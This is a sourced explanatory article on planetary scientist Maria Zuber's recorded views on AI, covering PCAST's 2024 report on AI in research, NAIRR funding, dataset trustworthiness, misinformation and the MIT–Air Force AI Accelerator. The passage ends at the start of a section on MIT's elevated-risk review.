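# Maria Zuber's public remarks on AI's opportunities and risks for science

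## Who is Maria Zuber, and what record is there of Zuber's views on AI?

Maria Zuber is a planetary geophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a long-serving science adviser to the US government. Under President Joe Biden she co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of outside experts that advises the president. In April 2024 PCAST approved *Supercharging Research*, a report on artificial intelligence (AI) in scientific research. It is the most substantial text on AI that carries Zuber's name, but a working group of ten other people prepared it. There is far less material on Zuber's personal views on AI.

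### Career and offices

Maria Zuber is a planetary scientist, not an AI researcher. Her MIT department page, *Maria Zuber*, describes her field as the structure and tectonics of solid bodies in the solar system, which she studies through gravity measurements and laser altimetry (mapping the height of a surface with laser pulses from a spacecraft). She was the principal investigator, or lead scientist, of NASA's Gravity Recovery and Interior Laboratory (GRAIL), a mission that mapped the Moon's gravity. A career summary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, also titled *Maria Zuber*, credits her with leading roles on ten NASA missions since 1990 and with being the first woman to lead a NASA planetary mission.

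Zuber worked in policy while continuing her scientific career. President Barack Obama appointed her in 2013 to the National Science Board, which governs the National Science Foundation, and she chaired it from 2016 to 2018. Donald Trump reappointed her in 2018. She had also served on a space exploration commission under George W. Bush, so Biden became the fourth president she had advised when she took the PCAST post.

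Zuber was MIT's vice president for research from 2013 to 2024, according to NTI. The job covered research policy, relations with federal funders, and oversight of Lincoln Laboratory, MIT's defence research centre, and more than a dozen interdisciplinary laboratories. In September 2023 MIT's president, Sally Kornbluth, announced a new role for Zuber as presidential advisor for science and technology policy. According to *Maria Zuber becomes Presidential Advisor; Search for Vice Provost of Research Begins*, in the student newspaper The Tech, the role would involve following policy trends and building research partnerships with government and nonprofit bodies. When Kornbluth named a successor to the research post in *New vice president for research Ian Waitz*, she added that Zuber would stay on as advisor.

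MIT's organisation chart still lists Zuber in that position. The undated entry, MIT's *Presidential Advisor for Science and Technology Policy*, includes oversight of the MIT Washington Office, but that duty looks out of date. The Tech (2025) reported that the office would pass to Karen Knutson, a new vice president for government affairs due to start on November 1, 2025. Zuber had been running MIT's dealings with government in the interim, after the office's director stepped down that February.

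### How PCAST works

Biden set up his council a week after taking office, through The White House's *Executive Order on President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2021). Apart from the president's science adviser, the members came from outside the federal government, and they served without pay. The order capped membership at 26, and Biden later raised the cap to 32. The council had 28 members when it took up its AI report.

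The science adviser automatically co-chairs PCAST, and under the order the president could add one or two co-chairs from the outside members. Biden chose two: Zuber and the Nobel laureate Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology (The Tech, 2021). Biden's first science adviser was Eric Lander, and Arati Prabhakar held the post during the council's AI work.

The order contains little about what a co-chair does. Co-chairs can request scientific and technical information from the heads of federal departments, who must supply it where the law allows. The order also mentions their "leadership and organization" of the council but does not define it. According to the minutes of two public meetings, PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2023) for May 2023 and PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council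 of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025) for April 2024, the co-chairs called the meetings to order, moderated discussions, closed the proceedings and certified the minutes. The order does not give a co-chair control over the wording of a report or make one the council's spokesperson on a topic.

Smaller groups did the drafting. PCAST could create ad hoc groups to do preliminary work, and its AI group had ten members. Zuber was not one of them. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Laura Greene, a physicist at Florida State University, led the group. The other eight members included senior executives from NVIDIA, Microsoft, AMD and Google Cloud. PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024) slides for the April meeting also list 21 people the group consulted, including White House officials, academic AI researchers and staff from Adobe and the BBC.

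Once the group had a text, its leaders presented it at a public meeting, the other members asked questions, and the whole council voted. According to a note in the 2024 AI report, working group members "participated in the preparation" of the report, and the full membership "reviewed and approved" it. The public minutes begin with the presentation of a finished report, so they do not show whether Zuber or other members requested changes beforehand.

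### PCAST's work on AI, 2023 to 2024

The council had taken up AI more than six months before Biden formally requested a report. Five dates matter.

- **April 4, 2023.** PCAST met Biden at the White House. In the transcript of the opening, The White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), Biden thanks Zuber by name. The discussion itself was private. Ambrose (2023), in *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*, could report its subject only from Biden's public remarks beforehand.
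- **May 19, 2023.** The council held two public sessions in San Diego, one on AI in science and one on AI's effects on society. Arnold moderated the discussion after the science talks and Zuber the discussion after the society talks.
- **September 27, 2023.** PCAST met Biden again, in San Francisco. The press pool report, in the archive of The American Presidency Project (2023), has Zuber among the participants. AI shared the agenda with extreme weather, the public health workforce and patient safety, according to a local television station's account, KTVU's *Biden pledges action on patient health, AI initiatives during Bay Area visit*. Biden used the occasion to promise executive action on AI.
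- **October 30, 2023.** Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among many other things, it directed PCAST to report on what AI could do for research on "major societal and global challenges".
- **April 23, 2024.** In a one-hour online meeting, PCAST heard Tao and Greene present the report and voted unanimously to accept it. The council published it on April 29.

How the council came to take up AI is unclear. *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) and Generative AI*, from a policy group called the Center for AI and Digital Policy, reproduces an announcement that PCAST had launched a working group to assess the opportunities and risks of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The co-chairs may well have helped put the subject on the agenda. If they did, there is no public account of which of them pushed for it, so crediting Zuber would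 be a guess.

Zuber's role advising the federal government through this council ended when the council did. Trump revoked the order behind it in January 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025). In March 2026 he announced 13 members of his own PCAST, according to the American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026).

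### Own words, minuted remarks and signed texts

Evidence of Zuber's views comes in three grades, and they support quite different claims.

Zuber's own words, meaning direct quotations from an interview, testimony, a letter or a press release, are the best evidence of her views on AI, provided they are about AI. When Biden picked her for PCAST, for example, The Brown Daily Herald (2021), the student newspaper at Brown, where she earned her doctorate, quoted her as saying in a speech that she looked forward to "continuing to advocate for science in a non-partisan manner". This is good evidence of how she saw the job, but it has no bearing on AI.

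The White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, an archived introduction to the council, has a quotation from each co-chair, but the ones under Prabhakar's and Zuber's names are identical, presumably because someone pasted the text twice. The quotation expresses enthusiasm about the administration's plans to "deploy science". The page doesn't show whether Prabhakar or Zuber said it, so it is not safe to use as Zuber's.

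Minuted remarks are questions and comments paraphrased in official minutes. Zuber's clearest one on AI is from the April 2024 meeting, where she asked whether the working group had discussed what makes a dataset high-quality and trusted. This question can be attributed to her more firmly than the report can, since nobody else in the minutes raised the point in those terms. It is a sign of what she thought worth asking, but it doesn't show how she would have answered. The wording is the note-taker's.

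Zuber, Arnold and Prabhakar certified the April minutes as accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge, which is a reason to accept the gist. But the minutes contain two spellings of one council member's name (Horvitz and Horwitz) and an unfilled date placeholder at the top of most pages, so it would be unwise to base an argument on a single word in them.

Signed texts are reports and letters that Zuber issued jointly with others. The 2024 AI report is the obvious example, although its cover letter to Biden ends with the council's name and no individual signatures. The letter opens its case with the prediction that AI "will fundamentally transform the way we do science". Zuber's name appears a few pages later, in the list of members, as one of three co-chairs. Zuber therefore endorsed a report containing that prediction, but writing "Zuber predicts that AI will transform science"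 would present the group's statement as a personal one.

There are decent grounds for thinking that Zuber agreed with the report's general direction. As co-chair, she had more influence than one vote in 28 and every opportunity to voice serious doubts. She attended the April meeting, the vote was unanimous, and in closing she and Prabhakar thanked the working group for what the minutes call a "useful and impactful report". But this isn't enough to attribute any particular sentence or recommendation to her, because people approve long documents without holding every view in them. The PCAST documents page lists 19 reports, letters and statements from the Biden years, on subjects from groundwater to firefighting to nutrition, and only one has AI in its title. Zuber co-chaired the council that produced all of them, and she is unlikely to have strong personal opinions on everything they contain.

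The report's omissions are even weaker evidence of Zuber's views. It was meant to cover research, and Tao explained when presenting it that the executive order had assigned other bodies to examine AI's effects on national security, education and labour markets. Finding little in it about jobs or weapons therefore does not show that Zuber was unconcerned about them.

### What others said in meetings Zuber chaired

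Most of the text in PCAST's minutes falls outside all three grades because it reports what other people said, and these remarks are the easiest to misattribute to Zuber. For example, McKenzie (2024), in *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research*, a news report for the American Institute of Physics, quoted Tao, a member of the council, as saying that AI is already "transforming pretty much every scientific discipline". Zuber was in the same meeting and voted for the report Tao was presenting, but the minutes attribute no such statement to her.

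Zuber moderated the questions at the May 2023 session on AI and society, after talks by three invited academics. One of them, Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, described generative AI as a threat to democracy. The minutes cover the discussion in one line, which names the moderator and the speakers. There is no record of whether Zuber challenged Kreps's claim, agreed with it or simply called on the next member.

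As a moderator, Zuber gave other people the floor, including on subjects far from her own. The day before the AI sessions, she moderated a discussion of American diets after one speaker argued for a new national institute of nutrition and another for eating more linoleic acid.

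## What has Zuber backed on AI for discovery and on access to computing and data?

By voting for the 2024 AI report, Zuber backed the claim that AI can speed up discovery across the sciences, and the proposal that the government pay to give more researchers the computing power and data they need for it. The arguments for both came from the council, and the minutes record only short contributions from Zuber on these subjects. She expressed thanks for the report, asked a question about datasets, and said in July 2024 that AI is among the things making research more expensive.

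### How AI changes research, in the council's account

The report covers seven areas of research, from materials to medicine. According to PCAST's minutes, when Tao presented it, he grouped the examples by three things AI can do: propose candidate solutions to a problem, speed up simulations, and analyse kinds of data that older methods handle badly.

The search for new materials shows how AI can propose candidates. Scientists looking for better superconductors, which carry electricity with almost no loss, have had to make and screen huge numbers of compounds, and nearly every success has come from trial and error. A model trained on known materials can predict which untried ones are likely to be stable, so laboratories have fewer to make. PCAST reported that company researchers had used AI to design millions of new materials, nearly half a million of them probably stable enough to grow in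 a lab. That is still far too many to test one by one, and a stable material may have no use. The council expected later models to pick out candidates with a particular useful property. This is harder, and by the council's account nobody had ever designed a superconductor from prediction.

Chip design is a more concrete example of the time AI can save. For each new generation of chips, engineers must redesign a library of thousands of standard building blocks, which can take about 80 person-months. One AI tool cut this work by a factor of more than a thousand, to less than three person-days.

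The council used weather forecasting as its example of simulation. The main US forecasting model divides the globe into a grid with cells about 13 kilometres across and calculates, step by step, how conditions in each cell change. It runs four times a day and looks up to 16 days ahead. An AI model learns patterns from past weather data and skips most of that calculation. One such model produced a week-long global forecast in seconds, with accuracy comparable to that of conventional models. The comparison overstates AI's advantage a little, because the AI model's grid was coarser (31 kilometres, so each cell covers nearly six times the area) and a conventional model had to supply the starting conditions. Still, the speed lets forecasters simulate hundreds or thousands of possible outcomes instead of a handful, so they can better estimate the odds of a rare event such as a severe storm surge.

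The example of new data comes from social science. Surveys are slow and many people don't answer them, but people also describe their towns and communities in social media posts. AI models can organise these posts on a large scale, and researchers can then compare what people write with conventional measures such as income or life expectancy. The council gave no figures and said the work was at an early stage. Jennifer Richeson, a Yale psychologist on the council, asked for current examples that bear on Americans' health and wealth. The economist Jon Levin replied that AI tools can now measure how federal programmes affect small groups of people, not just the population as a whole.

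### The case for shared computing

The council argues for shared computing partly because larger models tend to perform better, and few organisations can afford the computing power and energy needed to train the largest. A small number of technology companies therefore control most of the leading models and often keep them proprietary. These companies also pay far more than universities and government laboratories, which lose skilled people to them.

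PCAST thought this was bad for science. Other groups can't properly check a result without access to the model behind it. If everyone relies on a few companies' models, researchers may all miss the same answers, a danger the council called an "AI monoculture". The council also wanted a wide range of researchers to probe the models for biases and weaknesses, which is hard to do from outside those companies.

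The council's main remedy was the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme to give researchers shared computing, data and models, and help in using them. A two-year pilot began in January 2024. It has an open section and a secure section for research that involves private data. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy lead the secure section.

A federal task force had estimated that the full NAIRR programme would need about $500 million a year for six years, or $3 billion in all, plus donated resources. At the time of the report, Congress had not appropriated any dedicated money for it, and Tao told the meeting that the pilot was running on donations. The council therefore asked for NAIRR to be "fully funded" at the size the task force had planned.

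PCAST said US industry was investing tens of billions of dollars in AI research, so even $500 million a year would not have put universities level with the companies. But NAIRR doesn't have to match industry to be worthwhile. PCAST saw particular promise in using it to develop smaller models, which need less computing power and are still good enough for much research.

William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, made a different argument at the meeting. He said the United States risked losing its lead in AI through underinvestment, and that India had just announced $1.2 billion for national AI infrastructure. Dally may well have been right, but he had a commercial interest as well as a scientific one, because NVIDIA sells the processors that such programmes run on.

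### Access to federal data

The council also wanted to let researchers use more of the data the government already holds. Declassified defence satellite data could improve predictions of how wildfires spread, for example, and agencies' records of storm damage could improve models of future disasters. There was a good precedent in economics, where secure access to administrative records had let researchers measure how neighbourhoods affect people's chances of moving up the income ladder.

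Many of these records contain sensitive personal information, so agencies can't publish them as they are. Under the council's proposal, an agency would either let approved researchers work with the data under restrictions or release an anonymised version to a curated centre such as NAIRR. To anonymise the data, the agency can release only totals for groups of people, add a controlled amount of random noise so that nobody can pick out an individual, or generate synthetic records with the same statistical patterns as the real ones.

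Another option, federated learning, leaves the data where they are. For example, each hospital trains a shared model on its own patients' records and passes on only the resulting changes to the model. PCAST acknowledged that no technique gives complete protection, though such methods can greatly reduce the risk of a leak.

The National Science Foundation's (NSF) National Secure Data Service demonstration and the Census Bureau's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, both pilot programmes, already offered secure access. McKenzie reported that the council supported expanding both. When Arnold asked how open resources could also be secure, Greene replied that this still had to be worked out. Later in the discussion, Zuber asked what makes a dataset trustworthy.

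### The recommendations, the vote and a remark in July

The White House summarised the council's five recommendations when it released the report:

1. Expand NAIRR and similar efforts, so that more researchers can share basic AI resources.
2. Widen secure access to anonymised federal datasets, with safeguards.
3. Support AI research that brings together universities, companies, national laboratories and federal agencies.
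4. Adopt principles of responsible, transparent and trustworthy AI use at every stage of research.
5. Encourage new ways of building AI assistance into scientific work.

Zuber endorsed all five recommendations in the unanimous April vote. When she and Prabhakar thanked the working group for a "useful and impactful report", she did not single out any of them.

Zuber came closer to giving her own view on July 11, 2024, when she introduced a session on the future of research. According to PCAST's minutes, she listed the "ubiquity of AI" among the new factors affecting research, alongside higher pay for junior researchers, more expensive equipment and heavier compliance demands. She said some of these were positive, but all raised the cost and complexity of research while federal funding was flat or falling.

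This remark fits the case for NAIRR, since shared computing would spare individual laboratories some of the expense, but the minutes do not show Zuber making that connection. William Anderegg, a University of Utah biologist whom she introduced, came closer when he warned that private companies were developing many of the models and data that researchers use, which limits transparency and confidence in the results. There is no record of Zuber's response.

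### Doubts at the April meeting

Laura Greene, who co-led the working group, raised the most serious doubt about its examples. When Arnold asked how researchers would verify AI's suggestions in materials science, Greene replied that humans must take part in every step. She added that nobody in her field believed DeepMind's discoveries would help to identify new materials. She was probably referring to the half-million stable candidates, because the paper PCAST cited for them came from Google DeepMind. Greene studies correlated electron materials, which include many superconductors. Electrons in these materials affect one another so strongly that standard calculations often fail.

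Tao responded that laboratory experiments are the final test. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection. If every candidate must be tested, a long list saves time only when it contains a higher share of useful materials than an expert's shortlist, and Greene's colleagues evidently doubted that it did. Greene was considering interviewing researchers whose hunches about new superconductors had proved right, then using AI to search the literature for more. That would bring in human expertise at the start of the search as well as at the end.

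Andrea Goldsmith, Princeton's dean of engineering, asked how universities and individual researchers without enough computing power would benefit from faster, AI-assisted science. Tao pointed to NAIRR, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, said its pilot was giving priority to regions that usually have little computing power. Goldsmith added that proposals for computing time can be hard to write, which might undercut the effort to spread access. Tao suggested that, as a longer-term goal, NAIRR could host trained scientific models, which he said would take far less computing power to use. A small college would then need to request less computing time, but it would still have to write a winning proposal.

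### NAIRR and AI-assisted research in 2026

NAIRR continued under the Trump administration, whose AI Action Plan recommended an operations centre for it, according to NSF's call for proposals. NSF announced the centre in September 2026. It is meant to turn the successful parts of the pilot into a lasting national service, according to the announcement. *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects by then. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one project in which researchers are training a model to identify crop pests, using a dataset of more than 134 million captioned images.

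The new funding is small compared with what the council wanted. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will receive $35 million over five years to run the operations centre with a partner in Texas. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of the funding call, the award pays for operations and coordination but not for research or new infrastructure. The task force's $500 million a year was meant to establish the whole resource, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

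Other programmes fill part of the gap. In August 2026 NSF announced $100 million for state and regional AI computing hubs, and the same year it awarded $83 million for research data systems. With the operations centre, the total is $218 million over several years, less than half of what the task force wanted for a single year. Companies and other federal agencies also contribute resources.

The administration's flagship programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for science from federal supercomputers and datasets. *Statement from NSF Chief of Staff Brian Stone* says that NSF has joined the effort. The mission's aim overlaps with PCAST's recommendations on computing and data, but Zuber's council had ended ten months before the launch.

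The NAIRR projects that NSF highlights fit the council's view of AI as an assistant. In the crop-pest project, and in another that automates the planning of internal radiation treatment for cervical cancer, researchers chose the problem and AI handles a defined task within it. But these are examples NSF selected from work it funds, so they are only weak evidence for that view.

PCAST expected AI to assist scientists without replacing them, partly because it judged the tools of April 2024 "still quite weak" at creativity, analysis and strategic thinking. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the judgement may not apply to today's models.

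The council also wrote that human scientists "will (and should)" continue to direct research, which is partly a forecast and partly a preference. More capable models could undermine the forecast, but people could still prefer that humans direct research.

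## What has Zuber asked or signed on reliability, misinformation and responsible use?

Zuber's clearest recorded remark on the reliability of AI came at the April 2024 meeting. According to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (2024), she asked if the AI report had considered what makes a dataset good enough to trust, including any requirements to archive it and have it peer reviewed. At the same meeting she voted for a recommendation that researchers plan for AI's risks before a project begins. There is less on record about misinformation. Zuber moderated a discussion after talks on the subject in May 2023, but the minutes leave out what anyone said in it.

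### Zuber's question about datasets

The quality of a dataset matters because an AI model learns whatever patterns the data contain, including the errors. Models that predict protein shapes, for example, learned from databases of hundreds of thousands of known structures. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that his company's model AlphaFold had predicted structures for all 200 million known proteins, according to PCAST's *Meeting Minutes* (May 2023). A systematic error in the original databases could therefore reappear in many more predictions, which other researchers would build on. The error would also be hard to trace, because a model's output doesn't list the examples that shaped it.

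An archive keeps a fixed copy of the data, so other people can check it or retrain the model years later. In peer review, independent experts examine how a team collected and processed its data. The minutes don't show whether Zuber wanted to make archiving and peer review compulsory or was only asking if the group had considered them. *New Reports on AI and Scientific Discovery* (2024), from the Coalition for Networked Information, an association concerned with digital scholarship, points readers to a recording of the meeting, which would settle her wording.

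Tao replied that standards exist for making datasets open and replicable, and for tracking their provenance (where the data came from and how people have changed them since). He added that NAIRR could set standards for open datasets. He and Greene both cited the FAIR standard as an example of what is possible.

FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A FAIR dataset has a permanent identifier and a searchable description, people can retrieve it by a standard method, its format works with other datasets, and its licence and documentation allow others to reuse it.

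This answers the part of Zuber's question about archiving better than the part about peer review. FAIR is mostly about storing and describing data well, and a dataset can meet all four conditions while containing measurements from a badly calibrated instrument. Provenance records would help a reviewer find the fault, but someone still has to review the data. Greene suggested that AI could do some of this review by examining original datasets for signs of problems.

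In its 2024 AI report, PCAST noted that curating data is expensive and takes a lot of expert attention, and hoped AI would eventually automate part of it. The council also suggested that funders, universities and publishers may need to give more credit for producing a good dataset, since traditional measures of productivity tend not to count it. That credit would at least give experts a reason to do the kind of review Zuber asked about.

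The council also wanted permanent labels on synthetic data. It worried that without labels, later researchers could mistake synthetic records for observations and train new models on them, a problem it called "data pollution".

### Checks on what a model produces

Generative models sometimes produce convincing but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. PCAST explained that these models generate their answers from probabilities, so they can be wrong even when the training data are accurate. The council therefore wanted scientists to verify AI outputs by some outside means, such as a laboratory experiment, a clinical trial, a conventional simulation or a formal proof check, depending on the field.

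The council also wanted models to give well-calibrated confidence levels. If a model makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence in each, about 90 should be right. Researchers could then spend most of their checking time on the doubtful predictions.

In its cover letter, the council predicted that people will eventually use AI tools "with the same confidence with which we use calculators", but in the report it warned researchers against trusting a convenient tool without checking its results.

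A model can be accurate on average and still do badly for particular groups, so bias needs its own checks. At the April meeting, the economist Jon Levin gave the example of facial recognition, where the training data may represent some populations better than others. William Press, a computer scientist and biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, was less worried. He had used a language model to write code for analysing census data, then asked it how to check the results for bias, and it wrote code for that too. He thought today's tools weren't necessarily biased and could check themselves without the pride of ownership a human might have.

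Press's method takes little effort and is probably worth using, but it isn't an outside check, because a model that has missed a type of bias may miss it again when it writes the test. The council's report is closer to Levin's position. It recommended research on standard benchmarks for fairness and accuracy, and on tools for finding bias in datasets.

The report proposes the same safeguards for private data as for federal records, such as anonymisation and restricted access. It also recommends that scientists cite the exact version of any model they use, because another group may be unable to repeat the work with a different version.

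### Plans for responsible use

The council's main proposal for putting this into practice was that researchers seeking federal money for a project that uses AI should write a plan. They would assess the risks at the outset, including biased results, leaks of sensitive information, findings that nobody can reproduce, and harmful applications of the work. They would then describe how they intend to reduce each risk and how people will supervise any automated process. Many funders already require a similar plan for managing data, and PCAST suggested combining the two. It also wanted researchers to disclose any AI tools that will generate or process their data.

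In the PCAST slides for the April meeting, funding agencies "should require" these plans. In the written report, the council recommends that agencies "consider updating" their guidelines to require them. Zuber and the other members voted to accept the report's text, so its milder wording is safer to attribute to her.

Such plans would add to researchers' paperwork. Zuber said in July 2024 that heavier compliance demands were one reason research was becoming more expensive, though the minutes don't show her applying this to AI plans. The council recognized the added work and asked agencies to list the major risks themselves and supply model procedures for dealing with them. This would save time, but it could also encourage researchers to paste in standard text without thinking about their own projects.

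Saul Perlmutter, a Berkeley physicist in the working group, raised a problem that a plan would probably not catch. He said AI can make people "armed but dangerous" because it lets them produce what looks like real analysis but answers the wrong question. Graduate students typically take years to learn to avoid such mistakes. Perlmutter's remedy was teaching. In some new courses, students solve a problem with AI and then look for the mistakes it led them to make.

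### The May 2023 session on AI and society

Misinformation was prominent in the council's early work on generative AI. Six days before the May 2023 session, PCAST (2023) invited the public to send ideas on five questions, all about trustworthy information or manipulation. One was how people can be certain that a piece of media comes from its claimed source. Another was how to stop AI-generated noise from drowning out what citizens tell their elected representatives. The questions came from the working group, which did not include Zuber.

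PCAST's *Agenda* (2023) set aside 90 minutes for the session itself, including talks by three invited academics.

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, said ChatGPT had cited papers and articles that never existed, and in one case had invented a sexual harassment scandal involving a law professor. Engineers can fix individual errors, but he thought it would be hard to get rid of falsehoods altogether.

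Part of the problem, according to Mullainathan, is that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate these systems. Researchers can score a conventional model that labels medical scans against the correct labels, but they have no set of correct answers for most of what people ask a chatbot to write. He called for research on how to evaluate generative models and tell when they are failing.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, worried that language models' errors could spread from one generation of models to the next. Models write posts and articles, people put these online, and developers collect them as training data for new models. Acemoglu wanted models to give reliability scores and accurate information about their sources, but he warned that the scores would be unreliable unless people understood where the information came from.

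Zuber's question eleven months later was about a closely related problem, since a trusted archive would give developers data they could trace. Acemoglu's talk may have influenced her, but there is no evidence that it did.

The third speaker, Sarah Kreps of Cornell, covered political manipulation. In her experiments, most people could not tell AI-written text from human writing. She feared that some would believe everything they read or, worse in her view, stop believing anything.

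MIT's event page *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Meeting* (2023) links to a recording of the panel, which would be the best source for Zuber's own response to the three talks.

### Kreps's experiment with legislators

Kreps also described a field experiment on astroturfing, the practice of faking public support for a cause. She and her Cornell colleague Douglas Kriner describe it more fully in *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, an article for the Washington think tank Brookings.

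In 2020 Kreps and Kriner had students write left-wing and right-wing letters to politicians on each of six issues: guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. They trained GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on these letters and used it to write new ones. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,200 state legislators and compared how often each kind got a reply. The council's minutes also list members of Congress as recipients, but Kreps and Kriner mention only state legislators when they describe the emails.

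The machine letters did almost as well, with a reply rate 2 percentage points lower overall. The rates were virtually the same on guns and health care. On education the machine letters did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. They did worse on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but only by about 4 points.

These gaps are a little larger than they sound, because few emails of either kind got a reply. In the slides for her talk, *The Perils and Prospects of Generative AI in Democratic Representation*, Kreps (2023) charted both reply rates on a scale from 10% to 20%. At those rates, a 2-point difference means that machine letters received at least a tenth fewer replies. Some offices probably noticed something odd in the machine letters, one of which opened by introducing its writer as Rebecca Johnson, a single father.

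A reply is also an imperfect measure of whether a letter was convincing. Kreps and Kriner reasoned, plausibly, that a busy legislator wouldn't answer an obviously robotic message, but an office might answer politely without thinking about who wrote the letter. And the experiment didn't test whether the letters changed any legislator's position.

But GPT-3 is now a very old model. Current models make far fewer mistakes like the Rebecca Johnson one, so the gap would probably be smaller today. Mass campaigns are also harder to spot when every message is different. In 2017, only 6% of the 21.7 million comments that the Federal Communications Commission received on internet regulation were unique, which made the manipulation easy to detect.

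Kreps and Kriner suggested that legislators rely more on polls and town meetings, and perhaps on software that detects machine-written text. They cited accuracy rates close to 90% for such software. That is too low to filter mail automatically. If the software wrongly flagged one genuine letter in ten, an office that received 1,000 genuine letters would discard about 100 of them.

Some researchers think the wider fears about AI and democracy were overblown. According to *Don't Panic Yet*, a paper from the Knight First Amendment Institute, other factors largely overshadowed AI's influence on national elections, including politicians' own willingness to lie. Its reasons include that large numbers of people are hard to persuade by any means, and hard to reach when they have so much else to read and watch. These are good reasons to doubt that fake content swings elections, but they apply less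 to astroturfing, because a fake letter only has to reach one office, whose staff are supposed to read it.

The council's 2024 report left the authenticity of images and video to other reports ordered by the White House, so Zuber's vote for it is not evidence of her views on deepfakes or political manipulation. The report does cover some threats to the scientific literature, including an influx of low-quality papers written partly or entirely by AI. The council also expected AI to help protect the literature by detecting plagiarism, doctored images and missing citations.

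### Tao's advice on formal verification

At the April 2024 meeting, Tao recommended pairing AI with more rigorous tools, such as formal verification, in which a computer program checks every step of a mathematical proof written as code. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI produced the proof.

Formal verification is good at catching slips such as a sign error, because the faulty step would normally fail the check. But the program confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code. A person still has to make sure that this is the statement the paper claims to prove.

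Even so, Tao's advice is unusually easy to follow in mathematics. No program can prove that a dataset is sound the way it can prove a theorem, because the instrument may have been faulty or people may have collected the samples badly. To find such faults, scientists still depend on the records and independent reviewers that Zuber asked about.

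## How does AI fit Zuber's views on research partners, security and federal funding?

Zuber's own remarks on AI mostly concern who funds research and on what terms. In 2019 she defended an AI partnership between MIT and the US Air Force and announced a stricter review of foreign projects. MIT ended its work with a Chinese AI company the following year. In testimony to Congress, she has argued that keeping technology from China is worthwhile, but that American science depends more on talent and steady federal funding.

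### The Air Force AI Accelerator

MIT and the U.S. Air Force agreed in 2019 to launch the AI Accelerator, a joint research programme. According to MIT News' *MIT and U.S. Air Force sign agreement to launch AI Accelerator*, the Air Force planned to spend about $15 million a year on at least ten MIT projects in areas such as disaster response, medical readiness and aircraft maintenance, and its members would join the research teams. Zuber said in the announcement that the programme was in line with "MIT's core value of service to the nation", and that researchers who chose to take part would help "advance Air Force mission areas".

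In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *The US Air Force is enlisting MIT to help sharpen its AI*, Zuber said "No one will be forced to collaborate" and "MIT does not do weapons research." Military AI was a sensitive subject at the time. Google had decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in aerial images, after employees objected that it might lead to weapons targeting.

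The assurance about participation is consistent with the announcement. It protects researchers who object to military work but doesn't settle whether the university should do such work.

The claim about weapons is hard to reconcile with the work of Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT defence centre that Zuber oversaw at the time. According to MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory*, about 4,500 MIT employees worked there in fiscal year 2025, and 90% of its funding comes from the Defense Department. Air, missile and maritime defence received the largest share of the funding, at 20%, and tactical systems received 7%. The current contract to run the laboratory is worth $12.21 billion and lasts until March 2030, according to ExecutiveGov's *MIT Books $12.2B Air Force Contract for Lincoln Lab R&D Center Operation*.

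One defence of Zuber's claim is that the laboratory mostly works on things like sensors, communications and decision support, and a radar that tracks missiles isn't itself a weapon. This defence relies on a narrow definition of a weapon, since armed forces use radar to aim weapons.

She more likely meant the MIT campus. In The Tech's *Reif emphasizes the value of immigrants in light of U.S. government actions* (2019), she distinguished MIT's open research from the work at Lincoln Laboratory, some of which is classified. At a congressional hearing in March 2025 (transcript: House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Assessing the Threat to U.S. Funded Research*, 2026), she said that MIT does no classified research on campus and that when a technology becomes a concern for economic or national security, "we send it to a classified area".

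If she meant that, the claim may be true, but it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a campus project can stay open and unarmed while its results are used in classified work elsewhere, and Lincoln Laboratory was a partner in the Accelerator from the start. There is no known published reply to Zuber's claim.

Tucker Hamilton, the Accelerator's Air Force director, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that each of its projects needed both a military and a societal application. This requirement is easy to meet, because much AI research has both. For example, the programme showed that an aircraft can navigate by the Earth's magnetic field, which could help an airliner or a bomber.

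MIT and the Air Force renewed the agreement for another five years in May 2024. By then the programme had produced nearly 500 papers, according to the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator's *Accelerating Into the Future*. It had also put an aircrew scheduling tool into four flying squadrons and tested AI-powered autonomous flight. The announcement quotes Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL), but not Zuber.

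The programme now puts more emphasis on military use. *DAF-MIT AIA Hosts T3 Event*, an Air Force article by Leonard, reports that a recent forum was meant to help "deliver meaningful capability to the warfighter". US Cyber Command's training environment uses some of the programme's work on network security, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Military Fellows*. Zuber's 2019 comments are weak evidence of what she thinks of the programme today, because MIT then presented it largely in terms of disaster relief and medicine.

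### The elevated-risk review

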